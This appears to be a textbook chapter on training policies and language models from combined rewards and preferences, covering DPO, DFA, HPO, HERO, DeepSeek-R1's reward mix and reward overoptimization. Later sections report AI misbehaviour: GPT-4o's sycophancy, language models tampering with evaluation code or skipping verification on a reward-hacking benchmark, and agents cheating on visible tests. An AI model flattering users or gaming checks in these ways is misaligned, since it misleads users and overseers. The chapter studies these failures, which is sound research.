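Most of the methods so far train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train a policy on its scores. An algorithm can also fit the policy to the comparisons without a reward model. Researchers first made this work at scale for language models, using human preferences alone, and later added rewards computed by a program.

### Direct preference optimization

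Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an objective that was already standard for language models. The policy maximizes a learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

maximize E[R(y)] − κ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete behavior, such as a response to a prompt or a route across the lobby, and κ is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the behaviors that the new policy π produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

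This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/κ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the lobby robot's reference policy takes the fast route 80 percent of the time and the slow route 20 percent, and people's reward for the slow route is one point higher than for the fast one. With κ = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of the slow route by e², or about 7.4, so the best policy takes it 65 percent of the time. With κ = 1, the best policy takes the slow route only 40 percent of the time.

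For a language model, computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids this by solving the equation for the reward:

R(y) = κ log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + κ log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels if both responses answer the same prompt. The policy's own probabilities then predict which response people will choose:

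P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])))

In the lobby example, 0.5 × (log[0.65/0.20] − log[0.35/0.80]) recovers the one-point difference in reward. The program fits the policy to the recorded choices with the same cross-entropy loss that would otherwise train a reward model, and it needs no reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat reinforcement learning with a learned reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and summaries from reinforcement learning did so 57 percent of the time.

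### Chance and long tasks

DPO treats a whole response as one decision. A robot makes many, and each next state depends partly on chance. For a single action, the closed-form solution becomes

κ log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)] − V\*(s)

where V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s, including the penalty, without discounting. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that DPO still works if the next state is certain. The values of the intermediate states then cancel along a trajectory, just as the potentials do in reward shaping, and the starting value cancels between two trajectories that begin in the same state. Text meets both conditions, because adding a word to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence.

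In the lobby, the expected value E[V\*(s′)] usually differs from the value of the state that actually follows. Suppose the robot takes the slow route, which is equally likely to be clear, worth 24 points, or blocked by a trolley, worth 4. The expected value is 14, so a clear run is ten points better than expected and a blocked run ten points worse. The robot's choice and its log-probabilities are the same in both cases. If people judge by results, DPO will attribute the trolley's effect to the robot's choice. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also concludes that extending DPO to multi-step tasks is not straightforward, and relies on deterministic transitions to make the terms cancel.

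*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by assuming that people judge by regret. The right-hand side of the equation above is the optimal advantage, which already averages over random outcomes, so the policy's log-probabilities can replace it directly. The method therefore suits robots if people do judge by regret.

None of these methods uses an environment reward. Adding one isn't simple, because an environment reward scores one behavior at a time and Z cancels only when two behaviors are compared. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that an algorithm that learns from single scored responses has to learn the term that would otherwise cancel. The alternative is to turn the scores into comparisons.

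### The Dual-Feedback Actor

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, turn scores into comparisons. Their Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA) learns from pairs of actions in the same state, and predicts the preferred one from the policy's probabilities:

P(a ≻ b | s) = π(a|s)^α / [π(a|s)^α + π(b|s)^α]

The loss is −log P for the preferred action, with no reference policy. α controls how strongly the predicted choice depends on the policy's probabilities. If the robot takes the fast route 80 percent of the time, the formula predicts that people prefer it 80 percent of the time at α = 1 and 67 percent at α = 0.5.

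People can supply the comparisons. If an environment reward is available, DFA can also make its own:

1. It uses the environment reward to estimate action values.
2. It picks a stored state and the action the agent took there.
3. It finds the most similar stored state and borrows the action taken in that one.
4. It labels whichever action has the higher estimated value in the original state as preferred.

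The policy then trains on these synthetic preferences with the same loss.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that this loss can lead to the same policy as soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Let Q\* be the best action values when that bonus counts as part of the return. The theorem assumes that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model based on Q\*, with consistency β, and that all pairs of actions are equally common. If the policy can assign any probabilities in each state, the loss has a single minimum:

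π(a|s) ∝ exp((β/α) Q\*(s, a))

This is SAC's best policy when the bonus has weight α/β. For example, suppose the fast route is worth 30 points, the slow route is worth 24, and β is 0.5. People would then choose the fast route 95 percent of the time. The robot would also choose it 95 percent of the time at α = 1, but 82 percent of the time at α = 2.

### Tests with one signal at a time

The researchers compared DFA with SAC on six simulated control tasks: moving a two-legged robot, a one-legged robot, a humanoid and a snake-like swimmer; balancing a pendulum; and driving a car out of a valley. Each algorithm ran five times per task, for 10 million steps per run. DFA matched or exceeded SAC's performance and learned more steadily. On the car task, DFA learned a good policy, but the researchers found no settings that let SAC learn. Both algorithms kept only 20,000 steps for reuse, which may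 have limited SAC's performance.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that, with suitable preferences, "numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance". But the preferences in these tests came from action values that DFA had learned from the numerical rewards, so there was no second signal. The tests show that comparing values is a good way to train a policy.

The theorem doesn't fully explain these results either. It assumes noisy Bradley–Terry choices, but the synthetic labels always favor the action with the higher estimate. With two actions, the loss therefore keeps falling as the policy's probability of choosing that action approaches 1.

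A second test used preferences without an environment reward. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid for 20 steps, collecting positive and negative rewards, and 40 percent of its moves went in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Simulated teachers compared whole trajectories. Over five runs, DFA learned faster than two versions of reinforcement learning on a learned reward, and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. It also did better than an online version of DPO and a method called ZPG, which the researchers rebuilt because its code was unavailable.

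In the main grid test, a majority vote of 500 simulated teachers labeled each pair of trajectories. If one trajectory is better by 0.2 points, a single teacher picks it 55 percent of the time, but a majority of 500 picks it about 99 percent of the time. Real annotation is rarely this reliable. The researchers report the same pattern on larger grids with fewer teachers, including one test with a single teacher per pair. These results are stronger evidence for DFA than its theory is, because the proof for whole trajectories cancels the values of successive states, which again requires deterministic transitions.

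### Does it combine the two signals?

DFA can accept human and synthetic preferences together, but none of the experiments combined them. The theorem doesn't cover disagreement between the two, because it assumes that preferences follow the environment's action values. In the lobby, that would mean the managers value the fast route at exactly what it earns in environment reward.

If human and synthetic preferences conflict, the policy that minimizes the loss depends on how many there are of each. Suppose the managers prefer the slow route 90 percent of the time, while the synthetic preferences always favor the fast one. If there are equal numbers of human and synthetic comparisons, the fast route wins 55 percent of them overall, and at α = 1 the loss is lowest when the robot takes that route 55 percent of the time. If human comparisons outnumber synthetic ones three to one, the robot takes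 the fast route about a third of the time.

The ratio of human to synthetic comparisons therefore acts as a preference weight, even though no λ appears in the formula. In the control tasks, DFA generated 256 new synthetic pairs at every update, so a few hundred human answers would have little influence unless the designer repeated them or gave them more weight. The labels also omit the size of each difference. The fast route gets the same label whether it saves six seconds or a tenth of a second, so this weight can't be converted into a fixed amount of delivery time.

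### Hybrid Preference Optimization

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization*, did train on both kinds of signal at once. They wanted a language model to satisfy human preferences and also a designer's goals, such as safe content and simple language, which a program could score. Their method, HPO, learns the average score to expect for each prompt and subtracts it from a response's score to get an advantage A. It then maximizes

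preference objective + 0.5 × average of exp(5A) × log π(y)

The second term makes recorded responses more likely, especially those with high scores. A response with an advantage of 0.2 has a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −0.2 has a weight of 0.37. The preference objective was KTO, which is related to DPO but needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response. The score was 95 percent safety and 5 percent reading level.

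HPO was tested on five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest. The first column of numbers shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one people had chosen in the dataset.

| Training method | Preferred by GPT-4 | Less safe than the chosen response | Above ninth-grade reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO alone | 41.8% | 12.2% | 35.7% |
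| HPO | 44.4% | 10.5% | 24.4% |
| Score-weighted term alone, with preferences counted as scores | 30.6% | 5.8% | 12.5% |

HPO clearly simplified the language without making the responses worse overall. Its safety gain over KTO was well within the margin of error of about four points, and on one of the smaller models HPO did slightly worse than KTO. Dropping the preference objective produced safer and simpler responses that were much less helpful, so the two goals competed.

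The designer still has to choose the weights, which Badrinath and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. They prove that training reaches the best policy for the combined reward, but their proof uses a different version of the second term, so the weights in the formula don't translate exactly into a trade-off between rewards.

### Training on direct conflicts

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested labels that often conflict, a case missing from the DFA experiments. People had compared pairs of summaries for quality, and a program labeled the shorter summary in each pair as more concise. The two labels conflicted in 60 percent of about 93,000 pairs.

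RACO computes a DPO loss for each signal and adjusts the training step when the losses conflict. Suppose the two gradients have equal length but partly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.6. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on conciseness, an ordinary weighted step improves quality by 0.68 units and worsens conciseness by 0.28. RACO adds a correction toward whichever objective is doing worst. If the correction is 40 percent as long as the original step, quality improves by 0.51 and conciseness stays about the same. RACO also limits each objective's share of the correction to its weight, which keeps the less important objective from dominating.

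On two language models, training on the ordinary weighted sum with unequal weights generally improved the favored objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. However, Chen and colleagues prove that RACO stops only at points where the ordinary weighted loss also has zero gradient. RACO can take a better path or reach a better stopping point among several, but the designer's weights still define the goal.

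For control tasks, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) uses a constraint instead. Its method, PreSa, fits the policy to preferences about task performance while requiring it to make clips labeled safe likely and clips labeled unsafe unlikely. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the balance. In two simulated driving tasks with real human feedback, people judged 85 percent of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 63 percent for a method that first learned reward and cost models and 77 percent for training on a single overall preference. Each method was tested on only 30 drives per task. In four simulated ball and drone tasks, PreSa was also much safer than the method with learned models, but earned about half as much reward.

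### Working without a reward model to inspect

Dropping the reward model removes a network and a stage of training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites simpler implementation and more stable training as the benefits, and *RoDiF* (2026) gives simplicity as a reason to fine-tune robot policies this way. Gong and colleagues add that errors in learned rewards and costs build up over long tasks.

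But the designer can also check a separate reward model. Before training the robot, the managers could score a recorded close pass, see how many points it loses, and compare that loss with the value of six seconds. Nayak and colleagues expected people to prefer some actions that the environment reward penalizes, and their separate human reward with an explicit weight keeps that disagreement visible. The managers could also change λ and retrain without collecting new answers, or add the learned reward to a different environment reward.

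A DPO policy still defines an implicit reward, κ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], for any response y. In a multi-step task, however, this quantity is an advantage, so it depends on what is likely to happen next. If the policy was trained in one building, its implicit reward may be wrong in another with different corridors, even if people there want the same things.

When both signals train one policy, its probabilities also don't show which signal led to a decision. Suppose a DFA robot takes the fast route half the time. The managers may always prefer one route while the environment reward always favors the other, with equal numbers of comparisons on each side. Or the managers may have no preference and the routes may earn equal reward. The policy is the same in both cases, but only the first requires a decision about priorities. The managers can tell the cases apart by keeping the human and synthetic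 comparisons separate, or by fitting a reward model to the human answers and using it only as a check.

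## Task rewards and preference models in language model training

Developers of large language models combine the same two signals on a much larger scale. The language model is the policy, a prompt is the starting state, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The finished response is the trajectory, and it usually gets one reward at the end.

The environment reward becomes a verifiable reward, meaning a score that a program computes by checking the response. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the simplest version as

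r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in response y matches the reference answer to prompt x, and 0 otherwise

The task reward for code comes from a program that runs the response against a set of tests. The program can also check the format, such as whether the answer appears in a box. The preference signal comes from a reward model that scores the whole response without a reference answer, so it can also score a poem or a letter of apology.

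### Which prompts receive which signal

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompts used for reinforcement learning and how responses to each kind were rewarded.

| Prompts | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Coding problems | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs to fix | Tests |
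| Science questions | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic problems | 15,000 | Automatic check of the answer |
| General requests, for helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model trained on comparisons |
| General requests, for harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels |

The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct.

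DeepSeek-V3, an earlier AI model, supplied the helpfulness comparisons. It judged each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary that the user reads, which limits its influence on the reasoning before it. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the summary.

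### How DeepSeek-R1 adds the scores

In the final stage of training, the reward is

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

reasoning reward = accuracy + format

general reward = reward model's score + format

Math problems are scored only for accuracy and requests for poems only by the reward model, so no response can gain preference reward by giving up accuracy. Although the combined reward looks like a weighted sum with λ = 1, it never adds the two scores for the same response.

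The language reward competes with accuracy because it applies to every prompt. It is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language, and the researchers added it because earlier versions mixed English and Chinese. Ignoring the format reward, a correct answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while a wrong answer with all its reasoning in the intended language earns 0 + 1 = 1. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the language consistent and left math scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

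The training algorithm also removes most of the problems with scale and constants that affect other sums. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, 16 in this case, and converts their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers to a math problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Four poems with reward model scores of 7, 7, 3 and 3 get the same advantages. Doubling the reward model's scores or adding a constant to them would not change these advantages. The balance between the two signals therefore depends mainly on how many prompts of each kind the model trains on, and for how long.

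### Why the preference reward came last

The final stage lasted 1,700 training steps and used general prompts and their preference rewards only in the last 400. If each step used 32 prompts, as in the previous reinforcement learning stage, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 general prompts, less than a fifth of those available.

Guo and colleagues kept this phase short because they found that more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking". When they trained with the helpfulness model, its reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. Scoring coding problems with a separate exact check may not prevent this, because the same network answers every prompt, and training on one kind of prompt can change how it answers another. Concern about reward hacking also led the researchers to use no neural reward models on reasoning problems.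 Their published evidence is a single training curve, which doesn't show that 400 steps is the right number.

During the final stage, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 percent on Arena-Hard, both tests of general chat. Accuracy on the AIME, a high school math competition, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. The stage used both task and preference rewards, so these scores can't separate their effects. But an earlier stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning had raised AIME accuracy by 15 points, while AlpacaEval rose by 6 and Arena-Hard fell by 4. The preference reward therefore probably accounts for much of the later gain in chat.

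The Arena-Hard result calls for some caution because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so training used much the same standard as the test. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, are better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 shared first place there in late January 2025 after an adjustment for style.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

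DeepSeek-R1's developers changed the prompts and the reward together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on sets of 5,000 prompts containing math problems, chat requests or an even mixture of the two. The reward came from either a correctness check or a reward model that never saw the reference answers. The table shows percentage scores on two math tests and two chat tests.

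| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half math with check, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half math, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
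| Math with check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then math with check | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training only on chat requests with a reward model improved math almost as much as training on math with a check, but training on math with the check improved chat far less than the chat training did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already capture some aspects of correct reasoning. The check helped most on the AIME, which has the hardest problems.

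Training with the check first and then the reward model, broadly as DeepSeek-R1's developers did, gave the best math scores in the table. But the two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others, and differences of two or three points on a 500-problem test could be due to chance. The gap in chat scores is much larger, and it remained when a different AI model judged the responses.

The scale of the rewards mattered more here than in DeepSeek-R1, because the algorithm didn't rescale rewards separately for each prompt. In the runs that combined a check with a reward model, the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the check's range. They tested only small models that answered without long reasoning, so the results may not apply to models like DeepSeek-R1, which can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

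### HERO: ranking answers within a correctness check

Two signals can also score the same response. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for math because each signal has a clear weakness. On 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard for a program to recognize, the best rule-based check accepted no wrong answers but missed 32 percent of the correct ones, and a stricter check missed 90 percent. A reward model with a low passing score recognized 92 percent of the correct answers but accepted 46 percent of the wrong ones.

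A check has another weakness under GRPO. If every answer to a problem fails, or every answer passes, the rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Their method, HERO, first splits the answers to each problem into those that pass the check and those that fail. It then uses the reward model's score, s, to rank the answers within each group:

reward if the answer fails = −α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min)

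reward if the answer passes = (1 − β) + 2β × (s − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores in that answer's group. With α = β = 0.05, rewards range from −0.05 to 0.05 for failing answers and from 0.95 to 1.05 for passing answers.

| Answer | Check | Reward model's score | Average of check and score | HERO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 6 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
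| B | Pass | 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| C | Fail | 8 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| D | Fail | 3 | 1.5 | −0.05 |

Answer C is wrong, but the reward model scores it highest, so a simple average ranks it first. HERO ranks both correct answers above it. This is close to a strict priority in which correctness comes first and the reward model breaks ties, which are very common with a pass-or-fail check.

Tao and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the check alone, the reward model alone and HERO. They also varied the training problems, and tested each version both on problems that a program can grade easily and on ones that it can't. For the second kind, an AI judge compared the model's answers with reference answers. The scores are average percentages.

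| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Check alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

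HERO had the highest average in every row. Its gains were smallest after training on hard-to-check problems, where the check gave little useful information. Training with the check alone even left the model slightly worse on the easy-to-check tests than before reinforcement learning, when it scored 48.2. HERO also had the highest averages on a second model, but after training on easy-to-check problems, it scored lower on one of the hard-to-check tests than training with either signal alone.

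A plain weighted sum of the check and the reward model's score did little better than the check alone. The researchers tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check. On one of the hard-to-check tests, the best of these scored 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the check alone and 73.2 for HERO. Other weights might have done better, and the effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Still, the result suggests that the method of combining the signals matters as well as their relative weight.

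Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the failing answers. This makes sense if some of them are correct answers that the check missed, or wrong answers with mostly sound reasoning. Ranking them also means that when every answer in a group fails, the reward model alone guides learning. The narrow range of ±0.05 then does little to limit the reward model's influence if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns small differences into full-sized advantages.

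HERO also multiplies a problem's rewards by a larger number when the reward model's scores vary widely, to learn more from difficult problems. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this multiplier too. Tao and colleagues report that the multiplier raised the score on the same hard-to-check test from 69.4 to 73.2, but the test has only 250 problems, so the gain could be due to chance.

Training on the reward model alone could make accuracy collapse. On problems that are hard to check, the average score from the reward model rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Over the same period, accuracy on MATH500 climbed to about 75 percent, then fell below 20, and it was close to zero by step 150. The respectable scores for the reward model in the table presumably come from before such a collapse. Accuracy held steady on problems that are easy to check. Yin and colleagues saw no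 collapse with their reward model, but they used a different one and trained for only 60 iterations.

### What developers reported in 2026

Other developers adopted DeepSeek-R1's recipe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among the models that followed it, including its final stage, which mixes verifiable rewards with preference models.

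*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) similarly divides prompts by whether their answers can be checked. Rules check logic, code and instruction following, while another AI model checks science and math answers. In a 450-step test, using the AI checker gave results about 2 percent better on average than using a rule-based one. For prompts without a checkable answer, a generative reward model, which is a language model trained to judge responses, compares each response with a fixed reference response. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same split for a model that also accepts images, and adds penalties meant to discourage reward hacking.

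Many developers now use rubrics, which blur the line between a check and a preference. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, such as "cites a source for each figure", and an AI judge assesses each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that this extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes training depend heavily on the judge. Different kinds of signal can also complement one another. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a combination of rubrics, an overall score and checks written in code scored higher on an instruction-following test than rubrics or an overall score alone.

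DeepSeek has moved away from the recipe it made popular and no longer trains separate reward models that output a single score (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Instead, the language model judges responses itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this needs few human annotations and makes the scoring very robust. However, the model may overlook the same mistakes when judging as when answering.

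DeepSeek also replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning. It now trains separate specialists, each with rewards suited to its own field, and then trains one model to imitate them on responses that this model writes itself:

loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Here π is the final model, πᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. Training used more than ten specialists. Every term measures a difference between two models' probabilities, so the formula avoids adding a test result to a preference score. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the final model can inherit any bad behavior that a specialist learned from its own reward.

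### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI, a change in the mix of rewards caused a widely noticed failure in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

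OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users may also give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them.

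OpenAI believes that the thumbs reward and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that someone shares a poor business plan, and the main signal scores an honest reply 0.6 points above a flattering one. The thumbs reward favors the flattering reply by 0.4 points, and the other changes favor it by 0.3. The honest reply still wins if OpenAI adds only the thumbs reward or only the other changes, but the flattering one wins by 0.1 if it adds both. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own.

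Before release, the combined model generally did well on automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The user trial could even have hidden the problem, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just started using as a reward. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

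OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward, that the released model was sycophantic, and that the tests failed to stop it. It is more tentative about the cause. It calls its account of the changes' combined effect an "early assessment", says it "believes" that they weakened the main signal, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. Earlier the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct test of its role.

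OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback from users. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to offer volunteers an optional early trial and to give more weight to expert testers' judgment. Most of these measures make it easier to catch a bad mixture of rewards before release, but they don't determine how much a thumbs-up should count.

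## How the combined objective departs from the designer's intent

OpenAI believes that GPT-4o became sycophantic because of the way several rewards combined. A combined objective can also go wrong because one of its rewards is flawed. In the lobby, the program's reward may leave something out, such as the visitors' comfort. The reward model may give a high score to a route unlike any the managers compared. The managers may prefer a clip because the camera missed what went wrong. Even if both rewards are sound, the preference weight λ may make the wrong route score highest.

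These failures can look alike to an observer, because in each case the robot earns a high total reward by driving badly, but they need different fixes. Collecting more comparisons can correct a reward model, but it does little about a blind spot in the camera or a badly chosen λ.

### A wrong environment reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when increasingly capable agents train on a flawed reward. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic rules, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

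One of these proxies is the flawed traffic reward from the PBRR tests, which measures average speed instead of commute time. Policies with small neural networks merged the cars they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. For example, with 20 cars on the highway and two on the ramp, the average speed is 20 meters per second if the two merge and all 22 drive at that speed. If the two stay stopped on the ramp and the others drive at 25, the average is 22.7, even though the two stopped drivers never complete their commutes.

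Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in the true reward. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, when policies above a certain network size switched to a different kind of behavior. In individual tasks, making policies more capable through longer training, finer control or more accurate observations also tended to lower the true reward.

Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward would have missed most of these failures. The correlation was positive in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, including some where agents exploited the proxy. It was weaker for trained policies than for policies at the start of training, so a test on early behavior makes a proxy look safer than it is.

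Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as developers used more computing power, unless developers took countermeasures. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. Some models almost never took the shortcuts on standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions. This may be because their training suppresses cheating only when an honest solution is within reach. If so, greater ability could make exploits both easier to find and less necessary.

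Agents can also exploit a flawed criterion after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents built on current models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33 percent of the agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

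### A reward model outside its data

People compare only behavior that some policy has already produced. The reward model has to extrapolate to all other behavior, and it will score some of it too high. An agent trained to find high scores will tend to find that behavior. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward with many inputs may have extremely high values along at least one dimension.

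Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) showed this departure in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them from a simulated teacher. They then froze a reward model from a successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start, yet they never did significantly better than the original ones. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

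Timing was part of the problem. The learned rewards generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For example, a reward model might reward the lobby robot for approaching the desk instead of for handing over the parcel. The total would be about right for a normal delivery, but the robot could earn more by repeatedly backing away and approaching again.

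When comparisons continued during training, they could expose each new loophole as the agent began to use it. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw scores dip temporarily in these runs, but they found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Language models can fail in the same way. In 2025, Tao and colleagues saw math accuracy collapse when they trained on a reward model alone.

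### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its "gold" score as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized a language model's responses against the smaller models' scores.

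They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold scores closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

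reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. If a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. With 60,000 responses, d is about 3.2 and the gold score falls to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

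If the true score falls as the policy is optimized against a proxy, the proxy must have a different kind of error from ordinary noise, such as error that grows as the policy moves away from familiar behavior. Suppose the proxy were just the true score plus independent random error, and that both had normal distributions with equal variance. The true score would then rise, on average, by half as much as the proxy.

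*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models one such error by splitting the learned reward into a true part q and a spurious part s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose that in every clip the managers saw, the robot kept well away from visitors when it drove along the window and passed close to them when it drove elsewhere. The reward model gives equal weight to courtesy (q) and to being near the window (s), so α is 0.5. It scores the courteous clips 1 and the others 0, so it correctly predicts every choice the managers made. The robot later finds two new routes. One is fairly courteous but far from the window, with q = 0.8 and s = 0, and scores 0.4. The other squeezes visitors against the glass, with q = 0 and s = 1, and scores 0.5, so the robot learns to take that route.

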